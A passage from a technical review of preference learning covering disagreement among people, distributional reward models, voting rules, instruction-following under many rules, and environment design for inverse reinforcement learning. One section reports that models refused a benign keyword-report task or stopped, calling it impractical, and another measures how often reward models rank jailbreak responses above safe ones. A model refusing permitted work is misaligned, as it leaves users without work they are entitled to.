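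Asking the same person the same question several times recovers some of the missing information. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) finds that the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average value between two options. Halving the gap therefore adds a fixed number of repeats. The obvious method of estimating each person's values and averaging the estimates needs far more, in proportion to 1/Δ². These results assume that repeated answers are independent, which is doubtful when people remember their last answer. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses another approach, which is to record how long people take to choose, since they tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference.

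### One person with several objectives

A single person can also be hard to describe with one set of weights. A weighted sum fixes how much of one objective can be traded for another, such as one second of delay for every two extra centimetres between the mug and the laptop. This works well if the person would make that trade at any speed and distance.

Suppose the robot arm can take three routes, scored from 0 to 1 on speed and on distance from the laptop. The fast route scores (1, 0), the wide route (0, 1) and the middle route (0.45, 0.45). The person prefers the middle route because it does reasonably well on both. With positive weights that add up to 1, the middle route always gets 0.45 and the better of the other two gets at least 0.5, so no such weights select the middle route. Weights of −1 on both objectives do select it, so a learner that allowed negative weights could infer that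 this person dislikes both speed and distance from the laptop. It would then rank a route that scored (0.1, 0.1) above all three.

Thresholds cause similar trouble. Someone may insist on 20 centimetres of clearance and, beyond that, care only about speed. A weighted sum gives the twenty-first centimetre the same value as the nineteenth. The designer could fix either problem by adding a feature, such as the lower of the two scores or whether the mug is within 20 centimetres of the laptop, but would have to know what kind of preference to expect.

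In *LISTEN to Your Preferences*, Jovine, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied how well weighted sums match the choices of people with many objectives. For each of four tasks, a person with experience of the task described what they wanted and ranked a short list of good options. The researchers then drew 10,000 random sets of weights and counted how often the top-scoring option was on that list.

| Task | Number of options | Random weights that selected a listed option | Share of options on the list |
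|---|---|---|---|
| Exam timetables | 4,938 | 0.15% | 0.2% |
| Flights, Chicago to New York | 903 | 0.25% | 1.8% |
| Headphones | 77 | 5.5% | 19.5% |
| Flights, Ithaca to Reston | 216 | 34% | 5.6% |

The last column shows the success rate of picking an option blindly. In three of the four tasks, random weights did no better than that. This doesn't prove that no weights would work, because the random weights could be negative, and many would have rewarded things the person wanted to avoid.

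The headphones task gives clearer evidence about thresholds. When the researchers dropped the strict budget and required features from the request, the success rate rose from 5.5 to 24 per cent. They also had language models choose headphones either by setting weights or by comparing small batches in a tournament. The models that set weights chose much better headphones without the strict requirements, while the tournament worked well with or without them. The language models worked from written descriptions, so the study tests whether weighted sums can express what people want, not whether a learner could infer the weights from corrections.

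Trade-offs can also change with the situation. Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that the right amount of detail in a response depends on the reader's expertise, and so does what counts as helpful or concise. The paper offers no new experiments. A learner can use different weights in different circumstances if it can observe them; otherwise they are hidden context, and it will average over them.

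One person's choices can even form a cycle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says this happens when different attributes dominate different comparisons. Suppose someone always chooses the option that is better on more of three criteria. Option A ranks first, third and second on the three criteria, B ranks second, first and third, and C ranks third, second and first. This person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can represent those preferences, and the Borda count ties all three options. Three people who each judged by a different one of these criteria would produce the same cycle by majority vote.

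### How much do people differ?

Recent estimates suggest that chatbot users differ a great deal in what they value. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed about 115,000 votes from Arena, a website where people compare responses from two anonymous AI models. Another AI model graded each response's accuracy from 0 to 10, and the researchers estimated how much users valued accuracy, length and other features.

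Accuracy mattered most on average. If two responses were otherwise alike, a typical user would choose one that scored 7 for accuracy over one that scored 3 about 73 per cent of the time. But an estimated 16 per cent of users gave accuracy no weight, while a user at the 75th percentile gave it 1.6 times the average weight. Users also disagreed about style. The average user slightly preferred a response with a table, but 42 per cent preferred one without. About 46 per cent disliked emoji. Users agreed more about length, and only 9 per cent preferred shorter responses.

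The 16 per cent figure depends on the assumption that nobody prefers inaccurate responses. Without that assumption, the data fit equally well if 10 per cent of users mildly prefer inaccurate responses. Some apparent indifference may also come from mistakes by the AI grader. The researchers treated every vote as independent, so some of the variation may be within users, who can want different things on different occasions. The type of question clearly mattered, because inaccuracy counted against a response only about 0.6 times as much as usual on questions that usually call for long, heavily formatted responses.

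To estimate the effect of ignoring this variation, Fradkin and colleagues compared ways of choosing among ten models' responses to 4,916 prompts. Their baseline always used the model with the highest average value. Choosing the response that would best suit the average user beat this baseline 54 per cent of the time, and choosing with full knowledge of each user's tastes beat it 65 per cent. These figures are predictions for simulated users, based on the estimated preferences, and the researchers collected no new votes to check them.

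Other studies of Arena-style rankings also suggest that voters don't share a single preference. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) reports that most users' individual rankings of models show almost no agreement with the overall ranking, although some of the disagreement is probably noise, since one person's votes give a much less precise ranking than everyone's. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), separate rankings for each language predicted votes better than a single global ranking did, but separate rankings for each type of task did not. Dividing the data therefore helps only if the divisions match how people differ.

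### Learning a range of scores

If one score hides disagreement, a learner could estimate a range of scores instead. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In one version, the learner gives each option a mean score μ and a standard deviation s, and predicts that people will choose a over b with probability

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A large s means that the option's value seems to depend heavily on something the learner can't see. A second, categorical version assigns probabilities to a list of possible scores, which allows distributions of other shapes.

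The statistic r² summarises the disagreement in a dataset. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between options, and the rest comes from hidden context.

They tested the method on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. People had labelled half of the comparisons by which response was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. The training data didn't show which half a comparison came from. In the first version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The categorical version showed the same pattern, with 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. So the method detected that information was missing but couldn't identify what that information was.

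The researchers then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. The jailbreak rate is how often a reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one. The cautious versions judge a response by the 1st percentile of its range of scores instead of by its average score.

| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
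|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both new models did worse on jailbreaks than the standard one until they used the cautious score, so estimating a range didn't help by itself. With that score, the categorical model roughly halved the standard model's jailbreak rate but lost two percentage points of accuracy. The researchers tested only reward models and didn't train chatbots with them.

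Caution suits this dataset because a response that is helpful but harmful should usually lose. It may not suit the college chatbot, where a cautious learner might drop the Pell Grant material because students disagree about it. Different populations can also produce identical comparison data, so the method's estimated ranges depend partly on the assumed formula.

### When several people have a stake

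People who care about the result may also have a reason to answer dishonestly. In the three-option example, B wins with a Borda count of 0.7. If everyone in the majority claims to prefer C to B, B's count falls to 0.4 and C's rises to 0.5. Their favourite, A, then wins with 0.6, and the average value falls from 0.94 to 0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that RLHF has the same weakness. The danger is probably small when hired raters compare responses to strangers' questions, and greater when colleagues are training a robot they will all share.

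A machine that can identify its users doesn't have to give them all the same thing. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a version of Nash learning for people who belong to known, possibly overlapping groups. The method needs only one comparison per person. The researchers tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using six groups. One group included everybody, and the others were defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. They calculated each group's distortion by comparing what the group received with the best single mix of coffees for that group.

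The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12. Learning one policy for everybody raised the average but left several groups worse off than a random coffee would have. The researchers simulated the comparisons from the ratings and picked the groups partly by looking at a sample of the data, so the benefit may be smaller for groups chosen without looking at the data.

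The learner also has to know what the groups are. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that a learner can't identify hidden types of people from comparisons between two responses, and needs rankings of three or more. A compromise is partial pooling, which estimates each person's preferences separately but pulls the estimates towards the average, most strongly for people who have given little feedback. *PEBS* (2026) recommends this when raters use a 0–100 scale in different ways, because a fully pooled model fits an average rater who matches none of the real ones.

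If people have to share a list, it can at least include something for each large group. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a ranking of AI models in which the top k are collectively stable. For any model outside the top k, at most a small fraction of users, roughly proportional to 1/k, would prefer it to every model in the top k.

### When pooling is good enough

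Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pooling has worked well in practice for tasks on which people largely agree. Siththaranjan and colleagues help explain why by proving that the fitted scores rank options by average value if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. The three-option example does not meet this condition, because people disagree far more about A than about B.

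A shared favourite also reduces the loss. Brodkey and colleagues prove that their method's distortion for a group approaches 1, meaning no loss, as its members come to agree on the best option, even if they disagree about everything else. This requires enough data and a chatbot that is free to choose that option. Noisy choices limit the loss too. With β at 1, unlimited data and no limit on how far training can go, even Borda achieves at least 85 per cent of the best possible average value.

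Disagreement about individual responses may not affect an overall ranking. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared two pools of annotators, who reached opposite verdicts on 2.5 to 29.8 per cent of items, depending on which of five counting conventions was used. Under four of the five, both pools ranked the AI models in the same order. But the study covered only a few models, and small differences are more likely to change the order of a long list.

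The choice of voting rule may also matter less than the worst cases suggest. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026), choosing the response with the best Borda score won about as often as the Nash methods on all three datasets. But win rates don't show whether a few people lost heavily.

Borda can also be defended on its merits. It favours options that most people find acceptable and gives less weight to extreme preferences, so a small group with very strong feelings can't decide everything. Halpern and colleagues note the usual criticism that it can reward bland responses over distinctive ones. In the Pell Grant example, poorer students needed the extra weight, and comparisons alone can't show whether a minority needs it.

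Learning each person's preferences also takes more feedback than most people give. In Fradkin and colleagues' simulation, 40 choices per user gave 58 per cent of the benefit of knowing each user's tastes perfectly. Aiyer and Shao cite an earlier set of Arena data with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. For most of those users, a pooled estimate was probably the best available.

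## Fifth explanation: the learner loses track of constraints it has been told

Even if people write down every rule they care about in plain words, leaving nothing to infer, a language model may still break some of the rules. It usually breaks a larger share as the list grows, so part of the decline in reliability seems to come from how machines handle many requirements at once.

This explanation applies mainly to language models. The robot arm in the earlier sections multiplies every feature by its weight whenever it plans a path, so it always takes the laptop into account once the laptop is one of those features. A language model has no such formula, so there is no guarantee that every rule it has been given will affect what it writes.

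### Separating load from ambiguity

To measure the effect of load alone, researchers have to rule out the other explanations. They state the rules outright and choose ones that a short program can check, such as a banned word or an exact number of paragraphs. They also make sure a single response could satisfy every rule, because a model given two contradictory rules has to break one. Then they vary the number of rules.

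*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) introduces two tests of this kind. The first, ManyIFEval, takes 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, and adds one to ten compatible rules to each. The second takes 500 short programming problems and adds up to six rules about coding style.

With five rules, a program found that 57 per cent of responses obeyed them all, but the language model GPT-4o, used as a judge, passed 82 per cent. The gap was wider for longer lists of rules, so a study that relied on such a judge would miss much of the decline in compliance.

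### How small failure rates add up

Even a machine that handles load perfectly well has more chances to slip when there are more rules. If it keeps each rule with probability q, and its failures are independent, it keeps all n rules with probability qⁿ:

| Chance of keeping each rule | All 10 | All 50 | All 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 82% | 36% | 0.004% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 61% |

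In the top row, the chance of complete success falls from 82 to 36 per cent even though the machine follows each rule as reliably as before. A fall in joint success therefore does not by itself show that adding rules makes each one harder to follow.

Harada and colleagues' results show that both things happen. The researchers predicted how often a model would keep all ten rules by multiplying its success rates on the individual rules. The prediction was off by an average of 34 percentage points when they measured those rates one rule at a time, but by only 2 when they measured them in prompts with ten rules. Multiplication therefore works well only if the rates already include the effect of the other rules. Its accuracy in that case suggests that failures within a response are close to independent.

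One coding rule limited the number of characters per line. Gemini 1.5 Pro followed it 99 per cent of the time on its own and 20 per cent of the time alongside five other rules. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate fell from 97 to 2 per cent. Across the models, the programs still worked about as often as before, so the models were neglecting the side conditions rather than the main task. In the same way, the coffee robot would keep delivering the mug but take less and less care around the laptop.

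The researchers could also predict joint success from the number of rules alone. At ten rules, the prediction was off by 3 points when the curve was fitted to prompts with up to nine rules, and by 15 when it was fitted to prompts with up to five. Models that reason in writing before they answer did better than similar models that don't. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, went through the rules one by one as it planned its response.

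### From hundreds of keywords to thousands

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested much longer lists. In its benchmark, IFScale, a model has to write a business report that includes every word on a list, exactly as given. The lists range from 10 to 500 words. With 500 words, the best of the 20 models tested included 68 per cent of them. This is the share of words included, so it can't be compared directly with the joint success rates above. A model that included each word independently with probability 0.68 would almost never include all 500.

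The best models included nearly every word until the list reached 150 words or more. Others included a steadily smaller share from the start, and the weakest models' share fell quickly before levelling off at 7 to 15 per cent. Failures became mostly omissions as the lists grew. With 500 words, Llama 4 Scout left out about 35 words for each one it replaced with a variant, such as "accountable" for "accountability". Models were more likely to miss words near the end of the list, especially when it had 150 to 200 words.

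Some of the decline may have occurred because the reports were too short. When given 500 words to include, OpenAI's o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens (pieces of words), so roughly every third word had to come from the list.

These scores are now out of date. Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI systems, reran the test in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). It first retested three of the original models with the original prompt and vocabulary. The new scores were within 3 points of the old ones for short lists and within about 10 points for 500 words. Newer models then included all 500, so Arize expanded the vocabulary to 10,000 words to find their limits:

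| Model | Result with longer lists |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% of words up to a list of 5,000, apart from a dip at 4,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Very good up to 5,000, then often spent its whole output on reasoning |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About half of the words at 5,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Began dropping words at about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000 |

The improvement at 500 words is convincing, because the retest of older models shows that the test hadn't become easier. The figures for longer lists are rougher. Arize made only 92 calls to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek V4 Pro, including trial runs, so each point on the curve is based on few reports. It also removed dangerous-sounding words, because certain combinations made Claude refuse, and retried many of the remaining refusals. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and explained that the request was impractical, which counted as a failure.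 The limits at thousands of words therefore partly reflect refusals and the length of the output.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), which tested 10 to 160 rules, calls the decline with instruction count a well-replicated finding, but the evidence it cites is work by Jaroslawicz and colleagues and by Harada and colleagues. A separate study is a more useful check on Arize's result, since it included the same four newer models and gave them harder rules.

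### A dozen rules of different kinds

That study, *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026), uses a benchmark called Constraint Saturation Evaluation, in which a model gets between one and twelve rules at a time, drawn from 36 kinds. One prompt might ask for an essay about renewable energy that has exactly three paragraphs, never uses the letter "e", has no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". A program discards combinations that no response could satisfy, shuffles the order of the rules, and checks the responses.

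Across 15 models, the average rate of keeping each rule closely followed this formula, where k is the number of rules:

72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

So each added rule reduced the rate to 92.2 per cent of its previous value. The chance of keeping all the rules fell much faster, roughly as e^(−0.376k) + 0.003. The two formulas give the following rates:

| Rules | Keeps each rule | Keeps all rules |
|---|---|---|
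| 1 | 72% | 69% |
| 3 | 61% | 33% |
| 5 | 52% | 16% |
| 8 | 41% | 5% |
| 12 | 29% | 1% |

With one rule, the two rates are the same by definition, and the small difference in the table comes from the curve fitting. The best model, GPT-5.5, first fell below a 50 per cent chance of keeping all the rules when it had seven. Twelve of the 15 models did so at three rules or fewer. GPT-5.5 kept a single rule 98 per cent of the time, so if adding rules had not changed how often it kept each one, it would have kept all seven about 89 per cent of the time.

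The same model can include thousands of keywords but fail at seven rules because the kind of rule matters a great deal. A model only has to include a required word once, whereas the number of sentences depends on everything it writes. On average, the models included a set of required words 98 per cent of the time when that was the only rule, and 80 per cent across all list lengths. For an exact number of sentences, the rate fell from 100 to 54 per cent, and for paragraphs from 100 to 40 per cent. Arize's results, which are good evidence about required words, are therefore weak evidence about rules in general.

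Vasileva attributes the collapse to accumulation, as in the calculation with 0.98, rather than to particular pairs of rules interfering with each other. The evidence is the correlation between failures on two rules, which is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if they always happen together. It averaged 0.067 over 601 pairs. The largest correlations, about 0.5, were between rules that depend on the same thing, such as two that both require the right number of sentences. If this explanation is right, choosing or arranging the rules cleverly won't help much, and the model has to become more reliable at each one.

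The middle column of the table falls because load makes individual rules harder to keep, and the last column is so much lower because the chances of failure accumulate across rules. The failures aren't quite independent. If they were, a 41 per cent chance of keeping each rule would give a chance of less than 0.1 per cent of keeping all eight, but the models kept all eight 5.7 per cent of the time. Doing the calculation for each model separately and averaging the results gives about 1.5 per cent, because a few strong models account for most of the successes. The rest of the gap probably arises because some prompts contain easier rules and because some mistakes spoil a whole response. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, put its answer inside the requested tags only 47 per cent of the time, and without the tags the program could check the model's reasoning as well as its answer.

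The number of tokens available for reasoning also affected the scores. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when its output limit increased from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. With a larger limit, DeepSeek V4 Pro's score fell below 50 per cent at five rules instead of three.

Asking models to plan before writing made no consistent difference. They could handle one or two more rules when given a second pass to correct mistakes or five attempts at the same prompt. The five attempts produced only about two-fifths of the gain that independent attempts would have, because the models tended to repeat the same failure.

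An earlier version of Vasileva's study also tested ten image-processing models on selecting objects in generated scenes. Their failures had a correlation of 0.89, so the models tended to break many rules at once. Models that perceived the scene accurately performed almost as well when there were more rules. A robot that misjudges where the laptop is may also break many rules at once, since the same mistake affects every rule about the laptop.

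### Reasoning about stated preferences

*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tests preferences more directly than studies of formatting rules do, by giving models people's rankings and asking questions about them. It covers GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, usually with 30 prompts for each type of question.

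When the rankings determined the answer, all four models did almost perfectly on one person's list of up to 100 items. With 200 items, they made many mistakes. The table shows the range across the models:

| Question | 50 items | 100 items | 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which item is in a given position? | 100% | 97–100% | 50–68% |
| What position is a given item in? | 100% | 100% | 59–73% |
| Which of two items ranks higher? | 100% | 100% | 80–100% |
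| What is the order of these four items? | 100% | 97–100% | 45–80% |

Combining several people's preferences was harder. The researchers asked the models how many people preferred one item to another. They increased both the number of people and the length of their lists, so doubling the size quadrupled the data. Between sizes 50 and 100, accuracy fell from 100 to 40 per cent for GPT-5.2, from 90 to 57 per cent for Gemini and from 70 to 13 per cent for Claude. At size 100, these models' wrong answers were off by about three to five people on average. GPT-OSS-120B never gave the right count at either size.

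The answers were all in the prompt, so these errors come from the amount the models had to keep track of. The errors caused by size disappeared when the models could write and run code. The exact limits are probably out of date, because all four models are from 2025.

The study also included questions that the rankings couldn't settle. Suppose someone ranks four items A, B, C, D from best to worst. The ranking doesn't determine whether they prefer A and D together or B and C together, because A is better than B but D is worse than C. Given pairs of bundles like these, drawn from lists of 50 items, the models answered that they couldn't decide in at most 20 per cent of cases. In at least 80 per cent, they chose the bundle containing the single best item, a rule known as lexicographic ordering. They did so even when the other bundle had more than 20 items, and they rarely mentioned that this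 was an assumption.

The models filled other gaps too. When a question concerned items missing from someone's list, they sometimes assumed a typing error or added the missing items at the end in alphabetical order. When counting people who preferred one item to another, they often included those who had ranked the first item but never mentioned the second.

The researchers also gave the models separate comparisons, such as A over B and B over C, and asked about two items that no chain of comparisons connected. Claude and Gemini often picked one anyway, for instance the item that had won more of its comparisons. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B sometimes said there was no answer when a longer search would have found a chain. When the researchers offered "not enough information" as an option, all four models recognised unconnected pairs almost perfectly, with Claude and Gemini improving most. But the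 option also reduced Claude's accuracy on connected pairs from 100 to 33 per cent.

When the ranking didn't give enough information to separate the bundles, the models always answered wrongly, even with code, because they wrote the same assumption into their programs. A larger memory or a better tool can therefore remove errors caused by load without fixing those caused by ambiguity.

The hardest tasks required a solution that respected everyone's preferences, such as pairing people so that no two would rather be with each other than with their partners. Accuracy fell quickly as the groups grew, even when a solution was certain to exist. Stricter versions of the task may have no solution. When the models were allowed to answer that there was none, they became better at recognising impossible cases, but they also gave this answer more often when a solution existed.

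### From obeying rules to inferring preferences

Load matters for preference learning because a machine has to act on the preferences it infers. Suppose a language model correctly infers a dozen preferences from someone's edits to earlier drafts. If it then handles them as the models in Vasileva's study handled a dozen rules, its next draft will violate several, and the person will correct it again. A learner that treats each correction as new evidence might then increase the weight on a preference it had already weighted correctly. Anyone judging the model only by its drafts could also conclude that it hadn't learned a preference when it had only failed to apply it.

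But these tests count every violation equally, whereas preferences vary in strength and a reward function trades them off against each other. Someone who asks for 50 words probably won't mind 52. Models often came close in this sense. On the rule that every word in a response must be different, they earned 79 per cent in partial credit but fully complied only 28 per cent of the time. Joint success can therefore overstate the practical harm of load. The average share of rules kept can understate it, because it hides cases where the one broken rule was the one the person cared about most.

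The tests also leave out requirements that a program can't easily check, such as tone or tact, and rules that people mention at different points in a long conversation. They don't cover inference from corrections or demonstrations either. Inferring preferences could require a model to keep track of more than following stated rules does, since the model has to compare many possible motives as well as remember the evidence. But it could require less if the model uses a program to compare them.

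A direct test would give a model the same preferences in two ways, once as written statements and once through corrections alone, and then increase the number of preferences. Errors with the written statements would measure the difficulty of keeping track of many preferences, and any further errors with the corrections would mostly measure the difficulty of inferring them. If newer models eliminated the first kind of error but not the second, the main obstacle would be the feedback itself.

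## Does a more varied environment hide preferences or reveal them?

Whether a crowded scene hides preferences or reveals them depends largely on whether the objects in it move between pushes. In the five explanations, a crowded scene is mostly a source of confusion. An apple beside the laptop, for example, gives the learner one more way to explain the same push. But if somebody moves the apple before the next push, the learner gets a chance to rule it out as the reason.

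Suppose a table holds the laptop and 20 objects that don't matter, and a push away from the laptop also moves the mug away from about half of them. After one push, about ten wrong explanations remain, each being that the person wanted the mug away from one of those objects. If nothing else on the table moves, the same ten remain after a hundred pushes. If someone shuffles the objects before every push, each push has an even chance of ruling out each remaining wrong explanation, so on average five remain after the second push and 0.6 after the fifth. With 40 objects, reaching the same average takes one more push. People don't push this consistently, so a real learner would need more examples.

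Some environments also reveal more about preferences than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that what a learner can identify depends on which feature differences the available paths can produce. Teaching in one environment can therefore leave an ambiguity that teaching in another would remove.

### Lifting a cap

Changing a constraint can have the same effect as moving an object. In the earlier three-route example, rules limited routes B and C to 30 per cent of trips each, and people with very different preferences behaved identically. Now suppose only the cap on B remains. The table shows how four of those people would behave, with the reward for A still set at 0.

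| True rewards for A, B, C | Trips with both caps | Trips without the cap on C | What the learner can now infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.04, 0.11, 0.84 | B is worth 1, C is worth 3 |
| 0, 3, 1 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.19, 0.30, 0.51 | C is worth 1, B is worth at least 0.47 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.35, 0.30, 0.35 | C is worth 0, B is worth at least −0.15 |
| 0, −0.1, −0.2 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.38, 0.30, 0.32 | C is worth −0.2, B is worth at least −0.25 |

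All four people now behave differently. Fewer than 20 trips would typically be enough to tell the first two apart, with the evidence favouring the right one by 100 to 1.

The caps that still bind determine which gaps the learner can measure exactly, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorem implies. With one cap lifted, the person in the first row switches most of their trips to C and no longer reaches the limit on B, so the learner recovers both gaps. The person in the second row still uses B as often as the rule allows. The learner can measure their gap between C and A exactly, as ln(0.51/0.19), or 1, because they choose freely between those two. For B, the learner gets only a lower limit of ln(0.30/0.19), or 0.47, when the true value is 3. Since 0.47 is less than 1, the learner still can't tell whether this person prefers B or C, and would have to watch them without the cap on B to find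 out.

### Two environments that differ enough

The same idea applies to tasks with many steps. In a single environment, the learner can choose any value v(s) for each state and find a reward that fits the behaviour. In a second environment with different dynamics, the same reward has to fit again:

λ ln π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′|s, a) v₁(s′) = λ ln π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′|s, a) v₂(s′)

The subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the two environments. There is one equation for every state and action, so there are nk equations for only 2n unknown values. Cao and colleagues prove that the learner can recover the reward up to a constant if the environments are "value-distinguishing". Roughly, this means that any change to the reward, other than adding a constant, would change the optimal behavior in at least one environment.

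Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run:

rank[E − γ₁T₁, E − γ₂T₂] = 2n − 1

E is a matrix that copies each state's value to every action available there, so the columns of E − γT span the potential shapings of one environment. The two environments together have 2n columns, but the highest possible rank is 2n − 1, because adding a constant is a potential shaping in every environment. If the rank is lower, the environments share a shaping other than a constant, and the learner can't detect it in either, so the rank condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

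A small example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2024 paper shows that the rank condition can fail even when two environments are clearly different. A mug is always on the left or the right of a table, and a person with two buttons gets a reward of 1 for every step the mug spends on the right. In one environment, the mug's next position is on the left 75 per cent of the time, whichever button the person presses. In the other, it is on the left 25 per cent of the time, again whichever button they press. The rank is 2 instead of the required 3. Neither button affects the mug, so the person presses them at random, just as someone who wanted the mug on the left would.

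In a modified version of the second environment, pressing the first button when the mug is on the left raises the mug's chance of staying there by β. For any β above zero, the rank is 3 and the condition holds. But if β is only 0.01, the person chooses the other button 50.2 per cent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.8 per cent of the time. A learner would need about 130,000 presses to tell them apart with a 5 per cent chance of error. If β is 0.75, the two percentages are 71 and 23, and about ten presses would be enough.

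A learner with limited data could therefore pass the rank test and still infer the reverse of the person's preference. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour calculate that acting on this reversed reward in a third environment would lose about 4.8 points. They replace the yes-or-no test with principal angles, which measure how close two environments come to sharing an undetectable change. Cao and colleagues had also warned that their result would be unstable if the equations for the two environments were nearly redundant.

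Rolland and colleagues found that the rank condition held in all 100 randomly generated cases they tried, each with 18 states and five actions. It also held for two versions of a 100-cell grid that differed only in how often a move went astray. In the same grid, observing two people with the same preferences but different discount factors was enough, because an impatient person reveals more about immediate rewards.

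However, they also prove that the reward is never identifiable, for any number of environments, if part of the environment changes independently of everything the person does. For example, nobody can learn how much a person dislikes the rain by watching them move coffee, because moving the mug doesn't affect the weather.

Such gaps needn't matter in practice. In a simulated grid with wind, the researchers could not identify the reward, but after observing behaviour under four wind patterns they could predict it under any other. In general, they say, a learned reward will work in a new environment if observing behaviour there would add no information about the reward. Restricting the reward to known features can close the gap. In a model of company investment with random changes in productivity, the rank was 552, but identification required 799. When the reward was restricted to a weighted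 sum of three known features, the learner could recover the weights exactly.

### Choosing what to change

If new environments help, a learner should do better by choosing them. Amin and Singh illustrate this with an agent in a walled grid that always takes the shortest path to a square called x. The agent may want only x, or it may also value a square called y that lies on the way. When the walls are moved so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four, the agent heads for y, which shows that it values y too.

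They show that a learner free to create any environment needs few of them. It first arranges the states in pairs and lets the agent either stay put or switch to the other state in the pair. Each round eliminates half of the candidates for the best state, and a similar search finds the worst. In every other state, the learner then offers a choice between staying and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best one otherwise. It repeatedly halves the range of possible values for α until the agent is almost indifferent, which shows where that state falls between worst and best. It can do this for all the states at once. With an allowed error of 0.01, the whole procedure takes about 21 environments for 100 states and about 27 for 1,000.

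On this evidence, a long list of possible preferences is not much of an obstacle. But the procedure requires an agent that never makes mistakes, and a learner that can send the agent from any state to any other and observe its choice in every state. Amin and Singh call such control over the environment unrealistic. They also studied a learner that could only build walls in a grid of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10 and five were worth 1 each. The best of more than 1,000 attempts to learn from a single maze still misjudged some square by more than 5. They report that repeatedly choosing the maze that would rule out the most reward functions was effective.

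Later methods choose environments for less perfect demonstrators. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) describes a maze with patches of lava and three goals, in which the person always walks to the nearest goal. Repeated demonstrations there would never reveal the other two. The paper's algorithm keeps a collection of plausible reward functions and, for each possible maze, finds the plan that does best on average across them. The person then gives a demonstration in the maze where this plan would fall furthest short of what could be achieved if the right reward were known. In the paper's example, three mazes were enough to find all the goals and most of the lava.

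In November 2026, Villin and colleagues used a different rule, in which the learner picks the environment where behaviour would be most sensitive to the weights whose values are most uncertain. In a test with 100 random mazes, this learner needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as one that cycled through the mazes did with 100 demonstrations.

They also compared learners on sets of ten small environments. In some sets, the environments all differed from one another by about the same amount, while in others, some were similar and some were unusual. The table shows each learner's worst shortfall, multiplied by 100, across 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations.

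| Source of the demonstrations | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| One environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| All ten in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Wherever the current estimate would do worst | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Wherever there was most left to learn | 2.9 | 12.6 |

When the environments all differed from one another by about the same amount, nearly all of the improvement came from having several of them, and choosing carefully among them added little. Choosing carefully mattered much more when some environments were nearly identical, because a learner that took them in turn wasted demonstrations on those. When all ten environments gave the same information, choosing made no difference.

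A learner that copied the behaviour from one environment, without inferring a reward, had shortfalls of 15.1 and 20.0, which were smaller than those of the learner that inferred a reward from one environment. Researchers usually justify inferring a reward by arguing that it will transfer better than copied behaviour, but here it did so only when the demonstrations came from several environments.

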